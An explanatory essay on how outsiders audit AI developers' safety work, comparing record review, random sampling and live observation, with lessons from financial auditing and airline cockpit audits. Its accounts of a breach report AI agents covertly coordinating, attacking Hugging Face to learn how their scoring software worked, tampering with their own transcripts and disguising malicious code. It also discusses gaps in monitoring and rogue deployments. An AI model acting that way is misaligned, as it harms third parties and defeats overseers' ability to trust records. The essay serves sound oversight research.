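# Auditing AI developers' safety work: live observation, random inspection and review of records

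## What does an audit of an AI developer's safety work examine, and how can an auditor look?

In an audit of an AI developer's safety work, a person or body outside the company examines whether the company takes the precautions it claims to take against serious harm from its AI systems. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models, publish policies that promise certain safeguards, but outsiders ordinarily cannot see the test results, logs and meeting notes that would show whether staff keep those promises. Investors, who similarly cannot count the goods in a company's warehouses, have long relied on accountants with access to its books.

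*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for doing something similar in AI. Under the proposal, auditors would have deep access to non-public information, which they would use to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The paper argues for audits as well as describing them. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, co-founded AVERI, a non-profit think tank that aims to make such audits effective and universal. Brundage discloses in *The Launch of AVERI* that its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has a business interest in audits, and that five AI companies have offered it credits to use their models.

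### The work, and why testing a model does not check it

Safety work at a developer consists largely of four activities. Staff test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as writing working attack code. They monitor AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision, including agents the company uses internally. They handle incidents, which involves noticing that something went wrong, telling the right people and recording it. Finally, someone decides, based on the evidence, whether a model is fit for release.

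An auditor can check claims about each activity. For testing, the auditor can check whether staff ran the tests as the published report describes and whether they left out a bad result. The auditor can also check whether anyone looks at the monitoring results, whether news of an incident reached the people who were supposed to hear it, and whether a manager skipped the release checklist because the launch date was close.

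An auditor can learn very little of this by testing the model. A tester gives the model tasks and scores the results, and anyone with the same access to the same version can repeat the test later. But nobody can repeat the work staff did on a particular shift, so an auditor has to observe it as it happens or rely on the evidence it leaves.

A correct model test can also mislead if the auditor draws a conclusion about the whole from one part, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. A company may run a well-guarded public product next to an internal research model with much broader permissions. Engineers may relax a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may behave differently inside an agent that chains many steps. Strong protection of the public product also does little good if thieves can copy the model from a poorly guarded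 server. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the company as a whole. They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access and concentrated on what models can do. Assessments of safeguards and safety culture were comparatively rare.

Suppose that a developer uses AI agents internally, and monitoring software raises an alert whenever an agent does something that looks seriously wrong. The developer claims that a person reads every serious alert within 24 hours. In one quarter, the software raises 10,000 serious alerts. Staff read 9,900 of them on time and close the other 100 without reading them. No test of the model would reveal this, because the failure is in how staff handle the alerts.

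### When the auditor looks, and who picks what is seen

An auditor can watch the alert desk's staff and systems while the work goes on (**live observation**) or check documents, logs and transcripts afterwards (**record review**).

In **random inspection**, the auditor selects items or moments at random, so the developer cannot choose what the auditor sees. This works for both live observation and review of records: the auditor can watch the alert desk during a randomly chosen hour or read randomly chosen lines from last quarter's log. People often confuse how items are selected with how they are examined, as when they contrast "random checks" with "going through the logs".

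| | The developer picks | The auditor picks | Chance picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | The auditor watches a shift that the developer suggests | The auditor asks for the night shift, expecting fatigue | The auditor watches at hours that a random number generator selects |
| After the work | The developer hands over a folder of well-handled alerts | The auditor asks for every alert that staff closed within five seconds | The auditor draws alerts by random number from the full list |

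When the developer picks the alerts, the auditor learns only that staff can handle an alert properly. Targeted and random selection are both more useful. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, distinguishes three ways of selecting items: taking all of them, taking those with a particular feature, or taking a sample. An auditor may target suspicious items but may not project the result to the rest. If 60 of the alerts closed within five seconds turn out to be unread, the auditor has found a real lapse but still does not know how many of the slower alerts went unread. A random sample supports an estimate for all 10,000 alerts, but its chance of catching one of the 100 depends on its size.

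Software makes it easy to check every item for some questions. In the example, a short program can compare the opening and closing times of all 10,000 alerts. But it would find nothing wrong if staff closed the alerts promptly without reading them, so it can't test the claim that staff read them.

Random selection also needs a complete list to draw from, called a sampling frame. An alert missing from the list can't be selected, which is one reason the PCAOB has auditors test either the completeness of information the company produces or the company's controls over it.

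An unannounced inspection is a visit whose date the developer does not know in advance. It is not necessarily random, because the auditor may well have chosen the date for a reason. An auditor can also cover more than one cell of the table. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company for some weeks with access to its systems, staff and documents, so they can watch work, read records and draw random samples.

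### Good on paper, and good in practice

Financial auditors use two terms to distinguish a policy like the developer's from a practice like the 100 clicks. They call any routine that should prevent or catch errors a control, and under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing such controls, they examine each one for design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would do its job when carried out as prescribed by competent people with the necessary authority. Its operation is effective if it runs as designed and the people who run it have that authority and competence.

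The alert policy passes on design, assuming the company has enough trained reviewers. The 100 unread alerts are a failure of operation. An alert that a reviewer read but lacked the expertise to understand is arguably also a failure of operation, even though the developer's claim would still be literally true.

Under the PCAOB's standard, a control can count as effective even if it sometimes fails, because no system of controls gives absolute assurance. One unread alert in a hundred might therefore be acceptable, depending on the risk, but it would still make the developer's claim that every alert is read false. Whether the lapse matters for safety depends on what the 100 alerts contained, and nobody at the company knows. An auditor would do well to agree beforehand whether the audit tests the literal claim or a tolerable rate of failure. The two also need different amounts of evidence, since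 under the standard it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does.

### Kinds of evidence

AS 1105 lists several ways of obtaining evidence, and four of them apply easily to the alert desk. *Inspection* means examining records or physical things, here the alert log. *Observation* means watching others carry out a procedure. *Inquiry* means asking people. *Re-performance* means independently repeating part of the work, for instance by reading an alert and the agent's transcript and deciding whether it was harmless.

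The standard includes warnings about two of these. Inquiry of company staff is never enough on its own to show that a control works. Observation covers only the moment when it takes place, and the observer's presence may change how people do the work. For example, a reviewer will probably read an alert while an auditor is watching, but might skip it otherwise.

When the purpose is to test a control, AS 2201 also ranks the four methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. Inspection probably ranks above observation because a log can cover a whole quarter, while an auditor who watches the work for an afternoon sees only that afternoon. But the PCAOB adds that the right test depends largely on the control, including whether its operation produces documents.

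Reading a transcript leaves little evidence. A closed alert records only a name and a time, which amounts to a sign-off. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a body of the US auditing profession, warns that checking for a sign-off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. Auditors need evidence of what the reviewer found unusual, how they investigated it and how they reached their conclusion. For an alert, this could be notes or a system record that somebody opened the transcript.

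Even re-performance can fail to detect that a reviewer didn't read an alert. Suppose a reviewer marks an alert "harmless" without reading it, and it was in fact a false alarm. The auditor reads it, agrees that it was harmless, and finds no discrepancy. Re-performance tests whether the verdict was right, and if most alerts are false alarms, a reviewer who marks them all "harmless" without reading them will usually be right.

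Experienced auditors get this wrong too. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) reports on 309 audits by eight large US firms that its inspectors had examined. In 46 of them, or 15 per cent, the firm had signed an opinion on the client's controls without enough evidence. Inspectors frequently cited weak testing of this sort of control, in which a manager reviews results and is supposed to spot what is wrong. A developer's alert desk is, if anything, harder to test, because there is no settled standard for what counts as a careful reading of an agent's transcript.

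One partial remedy is the walkthrough. The auditor follows a single item from beginning to end through the same systems that staff use, asking questions, watching the work, reading records and re-performing steps. For an alert, the auditor would start with the agent's action and end with the alert's closure, questioning the reviewer at each step. This shows very well how the process runs, but it covers only one alert out of 10,000.

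### McKesson & Robbins

Ranking documents above observation makes sense only if the documents are genuine. American accountants learned this from McKesson & Robbins, a drug company whose fraud came to light in 1938. According to early testimony summarised by the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the company's balance sheet for the end of 1937 showed about $70 million in stock and customers' debts, but about $19 million of this apparently did not exist. The missing assets belonged to a foreign trade in crude drugs, allegedly invented by the company's president and his brothers, who all lived under assumed names.

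The auditors spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. They saw purchase orders, invoices and shipping papers, and five Canadian suppliers wrote directly to the auditors' offices to confirm how much stock they were holding for the company. The suppliers were dummy companies, and the papers were apparently false or forged. According to TIME's *Price, Water-house Pays*, the president always made sure that the fictitious department's records were in excellent shape, and one of the auditors, on hearing the news, called it "the best-run department in the business." The auditors told investigators that they had compared lists of stock with other lists, but did not mention going to look at any drugs.

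The profession changed its rules within a year. The American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) opens with an October 1939 statement that required auditors to be present at stock-taking "wherever practicable and reasonable", and to write to a client's customers to confirm what they owed. The Institute conceded that this would cost businesses more.

The new rule only partly addressed the old fraud, because auditors could still accept written confirmation of goods held by outside custodians, with further inquiries if the sums were large. From 1935 on, McKesson & Robbins had claimed that its Canadian suppliers held its drugs, so attending the company's own stock-taking would not have exposed the fraud, and only the further inquiries could have helped. In earlier years the company had claimed the drugs were in Bridgeport, and a visit to the warehouse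 there might have been enough to expose the fraud.

### How much deception can an audit withstand?

Tired staff could leave the 100 alerts unread without anyone falsifying records. An audit that can catch this kind of neglect may still fail against a company that falsifies its log. Brundage and colleagues built their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, around this difference between neglect and deception. Access to the model rises from black-box (the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs) through grey-box (a partial view of the internals) to white-box (a full view).

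| Level | Time | Access and methods it adds | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to versions of one system; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Gaps between documentation and practice; any intentional concealment |
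| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments; repeats of some internal tests | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring tools; collusion among several parties |
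| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; checks on hardware; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, down to fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor would read the alert policy, interview whoever runs the desk and mostly accept the answers. The auditor would very likely miss the 100 clicks. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could realistically expect to find them, because the auditor also uses logs and asks how staff work in practice. An AAL-2 auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so if managers had later added invented reading notes to the 100 alerts, the auditor would want the methods available at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

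Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but marked both dates as uncertain.

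The upper half of the scale is therefore a research plan, and its predictions of what audits would catch are the authors' judgement rather than measured results. The scale also expands access, time and methods together. If an AAL-3 audit did find the unread alerts, it would be hard to tell whether this was due to the years spent, the wider access or watching decisions as they happen.

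## What can a review of records show, and what does it miss?

An auditor who reviews records depends on what people or software wrote down at the time and on what the company hands over. A careful auditor therefore spends much of the review checking whether the records are complete and accurate.

### From a claim to a finding

The developer in the running example claims that a person reads every serious alert within 24 hours. To check this claim, an auditor must first split it into statements that a record could contradict.

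| Part of the claim | Records to request | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains every serious alert | Transcripts of the agents' runs; incident reports; changes to the monitoring software's settings | An agent did something serious and the log has no alert for it |
| A person handled the alert | Login records; the staff rota | A script closed the alert, or an account whose owner was on leave |
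| That person read it | The transcript server's list of who opened what, and for how long; reviewers' notes | Nobody opened the transcript before the alert was closed |
| This happened within 24 hours | Time stamps that the software set, not ones that staff typed in | The first opening came on the third day |

The word "serious" also needs a fixed definition. If engineers raised the threshold for "serious" halfway through the quarter, the desk's figures would improve even if nobody read more.

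The auditor then asks for the records, preferably raw and for the whole quarter. A monthly summary with the line "100 per cent reviewed" is only another claim. Records that staff keep for another purpose are especially useful. For example, the transcript server may well log each time someone opens a transcript, for security reasons, and the people on the alert desk probably can't edit that log.

To test whether the alert log is complete, the auditor picks agent runs from the computing system's own list, reads them, and checks whether the log includes each action that meets the company's definition of serious. A sample from the alert log itself, however large, can't reveal missing entries.

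To test whether the log is true, the auditor looks for independent evidence of the events it records. For an entry marked "read, harmless", that means evidence that somebody read the transcript. This test would reveal the 100 unread alerts, because the log contains 10,000 closed alerts but the server recorded openings for only 9,900 of them. A short program could compare the two lists in full. If the server keeps no such list, the 100 alerts look much like the others, and the auditor has to rely on notes and closing times. If the reviewer had opened each of the 100 transcripts for three seconds without reading it, the server would still have recorded the openings, and the comparison would miss all 100.

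Comparing records that different people made for different reasons can also expose contradictions. If the rota has one reviewer on an eight-hour night shift and the log has 400 alerts closed that night, the reviewer had an average of 72 seconds for each, which is probably too little to read long transcripts. A chat message asking colleagues to clear the queue before a launch would also suggest that reviews were rushed. A contradiction doesn't show which record is wrong, so the auditor has to ask. Records that agree can still be false, because one person may have written them all, as with the forged papers at McKesson & Robbins, or the company may keep a second set of books, as the operator of the Upper Big Branch coal mine did.

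Last, the auditor lists what the review could not check. For the alert desk, the auditor might write that the records show somebody opened 9,900 transcripts within a day, but not how carefully they read them. The auditor might add that one research team's agents run on a separate system whose logs the auditor did not see. Without such a list, readers are likely to assume the auditor checked everything and found it in order.

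### Reviews of documents at AI developers

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes that outsiders regularly check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage severe risks. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough for the risks. On the alert desk, a compliance review would cover the 100 unread alerts, and an adequacy review would cover whether 24 hours is fast enough when an agent can do a lot of damage in one hour. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

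The document reviews that outsiders have published are somewhat different. Anthropic writes reports arguing that its models carry little risk of catastrophe, and Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organisation that tests AI agents and studies their risks, checks the argument. METR's first such review was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) concerns the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages it had cut from the public version, and a draft of an internal review. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main supporting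 claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR also said it would have been less confident overall if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

Some of the most useful information came from the answers rather than the report. METR learned that Anthropic's scan for training environments that reward a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4 per cent of the environments. Anthropic had done a basic manual check of those, which removed most of the worry. METR also learned that a test of the model's ability to carry out a hidden side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. This was mildly reassuring about the model, but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

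METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) gives a clear example of tracing a published claim back to the underlying record. To show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five had at first given an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned through correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The published claim was therefore inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

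The survey form was also a problem because its lowest option was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero. Nobody could have discovered this from the published result. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the original report, such as METR's own tests and the months of public use. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

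These are good results for a method that needs little more than documents and correspondence. But METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees, so it could not check for itself whether any of them had felt pressure to change their answer. Both reviews dealt with whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions about risk, which is a different question from whether staff carry out the safeguards every day. An auditor of the alert desk would need more routine records. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists two further reviews, from October and November 2026, of sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

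For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) answered questions about how they used AI internally, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving. They also gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR combined the answers with its own tests and public sources. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

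Answers of this kind let an outsider compare companies, which is difficult with documents that each company wrote in its own way. They are weak evidence, because they amount to inquiry, the method that the PCAOB ranks lowest for testing a control. The set of answers may also be incomplete, because any company could leave the exercise silently before approving the use of its information. A reader can't tell from the list of participants whether a company with worse answers dropped out.

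### The Hugging Face investigation

The largest review of an AI developer's internal records so far followed a breach in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many had found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. At the end of July, OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigate. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), this was the only external investigation of the breach.

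OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal what they were doing, whether they collaborated, and whether the exercise itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. The investigators therefore studied the AI agents' behaviour in great detail but hardly examined whether OpenAI's staff had done their safety work, so their study is useful to auditors mainly for its method.

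The agreement was also narrower than what METR had recommended just before. A thorough investigation would also cover the causes of such behaviour in training and could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*), while the plan at OpenAI was for two days.

On their first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. Each transcript records a single agent's run, including its written reasoning, and most are very long. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, along with a full copy of the message board, which arrived late on the last day. In their draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were, and they described a broader set of records that would resolve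 this. OpenAI answered that those records would take substantially longer to assemble, and that it preferred to go ahead with the limitation stated openly.

OpenAI invited the investigators back for a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, to clear up how it had assembled the data. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They could find the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

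OpenAI staff had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but most of the relevant activity was missing from them. Only a random sample from a separate record showed how much. Searching this way is a sensible start to an investigation, and nothing suggests that the staff meant to mislead anyone.

On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. It had selected them by a simple rule meant to catch every agent that used the board that week. The investigators repeated the test with a new sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and attributed six more to an agent in the set, leaving one unexplained. METR concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps or broke off early, so they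 contained only a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity.

I would put slightly less weight on "well over".

With one failure in a sample of 100, the true share of messages from agents outside the set could still be close to 5 per cent. Because all the sampled messages came from one board, the test also could not detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators did find some communication in other places, and judged it to be a small minority.

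After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. The extra records, which made the set nearly complete, let them work out who had written and read which messages, and reconstruct several large joint projects. The investigators also corrected some misreadings. For two visits they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of these projects, but it was the name of an agent. In the end, they found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the software that scored their exercises worked.

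The investigators did not discover until their third visit that some of the records were false. Agents had tampered with at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, so that some entries did not match what the agent had done. An earlier search for deception had missed this. All the cases found were small and obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Technical protection of logs can make tampering easier to detect. Without it, an auditor checking whether recorded events happened needs a second record that the same agent could not have accessed.

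The investigators could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but could not recreate a situation to see whether the model would do the same again. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, which helped them understand how OpenAI had assembled the datasets.

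### $400,000 of reading

Three people can't read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR took no payment.

The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check, and some errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. An agent in the incident had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the AI-written summary of the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did some of the analysis, was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed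 no lies in its analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them.

The investigators thought that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Most auditors who review AI agents' logs will probably face the same choice between using AI that makes such errors and not finishing in time, because the volume of logs grows with the number of agents but the number of auditors doesn't.

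Even the message count depends on how one reads the records, and METR gives several counts that differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 20 million | Every file and folder in the storage area that held the board, most of them not messages |
| About 1.2 million | Entries that carried the agents' usual marker for messages; 87 per cent of these are fragments of files |
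| About 150,000 | Entries in the partial reconstruction that the investigators had at the start of the first visit |
| About 110,000 | Messages that AI agents later pieced together from the transcripts, including duplicates and probably many failed attempts to post |
| More than 70,000 | Separate messages and files: about 63,000 messages, about 6,000 files and a few thousand probable ones |

The lowest figure best measures how much the agents sent to one another, because it counts each file once, even if the agents split it into pieces. The 110,000 figure comes from a dataset that the investigators built to sort messages by topic, and they expected it to overcount.

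### Which lapses leave a trace

The investigators reconstructed a week in July from records they first saw at the end of the month. They could also search for rare events. In about 1,300 transcripts, they found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. Someone watching ten of those runs live would probably have seen no such case, and could not have estimated how rare they were.

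Records are also good for auditing the alert desk. An auditor can use the log to find the one alert that waited nine days, calculate how often each reviewer was late, and compare weekends with weekdays. Approvals and change histories usually show who raised the threshold for a serious alert and who agreed to it, if people made the decision in writing.

A review of records can miss activity that was never recorded. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions an incident involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic had not logged. It also points out that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in a part of its operations where monitoring sampled only 0.2 per cent of activity. At that rate, a lapse that leaves a single trace has a 1 in 500 chance of being examined. An auditor who reviewed only the sampled activity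 would very probably find no sign of such a lapse, and might wrongly conclude that none had occurred.

Selection is harder to notice than a gap, because the records that remain can all be genuine. OpenAI's first 285 transcripts were all real records of the incident, but together they left out most of it. On the alert desk, a manager who sends the auditor the alerts "relevant to the audit" might make a similar omission in good faith.

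Records reveal the least about informal practice. Reviewers may have agreed over lunch that alerts from one noisy tool are always harmless and can be closed unopened. The log would show that staff closed these alerts quickly, but not why, and a new reviewer would learn the rule from a colleague, not from the written policy. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that risks which depend on a developer's live systems and internal practices are "difficult (or even impossible)" to assess directly and securely from material that the developer can share with outsiders. An auditor who notices the short closing times can ask about them, but the reviewers may describe the official procedure instead of what they do.

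## What does watching the work in progress add?

Live observation can reveal practices that nobody wrote down, and it lets the auditor test a safeguard while it is running. For example, if reviewers have agreed among themselves to close certain alerts without opening them, an auditor who asks about it may hear only the official procedure, but one who sits beside them for a few shifts has a fair chance of seeing it happen. Live observation can also fail badly, even when inspectors have been on site for years.

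### At the alert desk

An observer's simplest option is to follow one alert from the agent's action to the reviewer's decision, as financial auditors do in a walkthrough. The alert may pass through several programs run by different teams. One program flags the agent's run, another filters out flags that look unimportant, and a third summarises the rest for a human reviewer. Each team may keep good records of its own step while nobody counts the flags that one program raises and the next discards. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company can therefore detect harmful behaviour but never review it. They report that Anthropic, by its own account, has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring, and that it occasionally updates filters without measuring how the changes affect the share of harmful behaviour they miss.

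Following an alert also shows the observer which settings are in force that day. A document may be out of date, and a summary figure can leave out a setting that matters. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read its agents' written reasoning did not run on the hacking exercises that led to the Hugging Face breach. Both statements can be true, because a tiny share of the traffic can include the most dangerous part. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring requirements. An auditor who had asked an engineer to show which kinds of run the monitors covered might have spotted the gap before the breach, but only by thinking to ask about hacking exercises.

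The observer can ask a reviewer to demonstrate the procedure and explain each step aloud. The reviewer might say "that tool always does this" and close the alert, revealing an unwritten rule that the observer could not have learned from the log. The demonstration might also show that the reviewer's account cannot open one research team's transcripts, so the desk has judged that team's alerts from summaries for months. A demonstration shows whether staff can follow the procedure, but it is weaker evidence that they do so on a night shift.

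The minutes of a release meeting may record only that the model was approved, while an auditor in the room would also know whether anyone objected and whether the people deciding had read the test results. Charnock and colleagues recommend that auditors attend meetings about releases and incidents to see whether the decisions depart from the written process.

An auditor can also test a running safeguard. With the company's agreement, the auditor starts an agent run in a closed environment, has the agent do something that the policy defines as serious, and measures how long it takes for an alert to appear and for a person to read it. Such tests can trigger false alarms or disrupt real work, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tag the auditor's traffic. But if the reviewers can see the tag, the test no longer measures how they treat an ordinary alert, so someone outside the review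 team would have to be the one who can identify the tagged traffic.

Staff often know where a safeguard is weak before anyone writes it down. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to disclose more in informal conversation than through formal channels, possibly including concerns they have not raised with management. They also propose asking technical staff whether they expect the company's current alignment techniques (its methods for making models pursue the intended goals) to remain reliable over the next three, six and twelve months. Few companies would have the answers on file. Such doubts are only leads, which the auditor still has to check against logs or with a test. Staff may also hold back or move their discussions elsewhere because an auditor is present.

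Throughout, the observer checks what staff do against the written rule. A departure may be a lapse, but the rule may also be unworkable. For example, no reviewer can follow a policy that requires reading a 200-page transcript in ten minutes.

Live observation helps only if the observer is there at the right time. If the 100 unread alerts piled up over three hectic nights before a launch, an observer who worked only office hours would not have seen it happen. AI agents mostly work too fast for anyone to watch, so live observation is mainly a way to check the people and safeguards around them.

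### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment at an AI developer took place in early 2026. METR's *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks red-teaming part of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. In red-teaming, a tester attacks a system to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered questions and commented on his work throughout.

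Rein found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic, and an outsider without knowledge of the company's infrastructure would probably have missed at least some of them. Anthropic had fixed some of the weaknesses by the time METR published its account. In METR's view, none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had reviewed from documents that same month. The exercise also gave Anthropic material for improving its monitors, including recorded agent runs that contain hidden attacks and a small set of test questions about attack strategies.

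This is good evidence that access to live systems reveals things that documents do not. METR's document review had found faults of a different kind, in Anthropic's argument and evidence. However, the pilot does not measure how much observation adds, because one skilled person looked at part of one company's systems, and there was no comparison with an equally skilled person who spent the same three weeks on documents alone.

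The pilot also barely tested the claim about the alert desk. It tested the software meant to detect bad behaviour, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR's published account does not mention any assessment of whether an alert reaches the right person and whether that person reviews it in time. They describe the pilot as a one-off with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Outsiders cannot easily judge its full results because the public has seen only excerpts of Rein's 26-page report, which went to Anthropic and, with redactions, to some of his METR colleagues.

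### Observers in the cockpit

Airlines have watched routine work far more systematically than anyone has at an AI developer. In 1994, Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots were using their teamwork training on ordinary flights. Its only evidence came from simulator sessions and from line checks, in which an examiner rides along and assesses the crew. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, describe how Delta and the University of Texas instead sent trained observers on more than 450 scheduled flights within three months. Continental Airlines helped develop the idea into the Line Operations Safety Audit, or LOSA, in 1996.

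An observer sits in the jumpseat, a spare seat in the cockpit, and records three kinds of event on a standard form. *Threats* are difficulties the crew did not cause, such as a storm or a confusing instruction from air traffic control. *Errors* are the crew's own departures from what they or the airline intended. An *undesired aircraft state* is a position, speed or configuration that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces the safety margin, such as heading for the wrong runway. For each error, the observer notes who caught it, if anyone, and what happened next. The observer also writes an account of the whole flight. Klinect and colleagues say writing up one flight commonly takes three to four hours.

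*Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide to LOSA, recommends that airlines use it alongside two other sources of safety data. The last column of the table below adds the nearest equivalent at the alert desk.

| Source | What gets an event into the data | Whose view it gives | At the alert desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-recorder data | The aircraft exceeds a set limit | The aircraft's | Automatic logs |
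| Voluntary reports | A crew decides to report something | The pilots' | Incident reports by staff |
| LOSA | An observer is on the flight, whether or not anything goes wrong | A neutral third party's | An auditor beside the reviewer |

Because LOSA includes flights on which nothing went wrong, an airline can calculate how common a practice is. In the guide's example, if 5 per cent of crews leave out a required callout, those crews may have a problem, but if half do, the fault probably lies in the procedure. An observer can also see shortcuts that pilots rarely take during a line check, when they follow procedures strictly.

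Most of LOSA's rules exist to stop pilots from treating it as a line check. Observers record no names, dates or flight numbers. A crew can refuse an observer without giving a reason. Management and the pilots' association sponsor the audit together, and the FAA advises airlines not to start without the pilots' endorsement. Klinect and colleagues knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over anything seen on more than 2,200 LOSA flights.

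Other rules protect the quality of the data. The guide recommends at least 50 flights for each type of aircraft, divided roughly in proportion to how often each type flies. Observers train for several days, go out on one or two flights, and then return to compare notes. A panel from the airline later reviews the entries and removes any "error" that broke no written procedure. The project takes six to twelve months, and the FAA recommends repeating it every three years.

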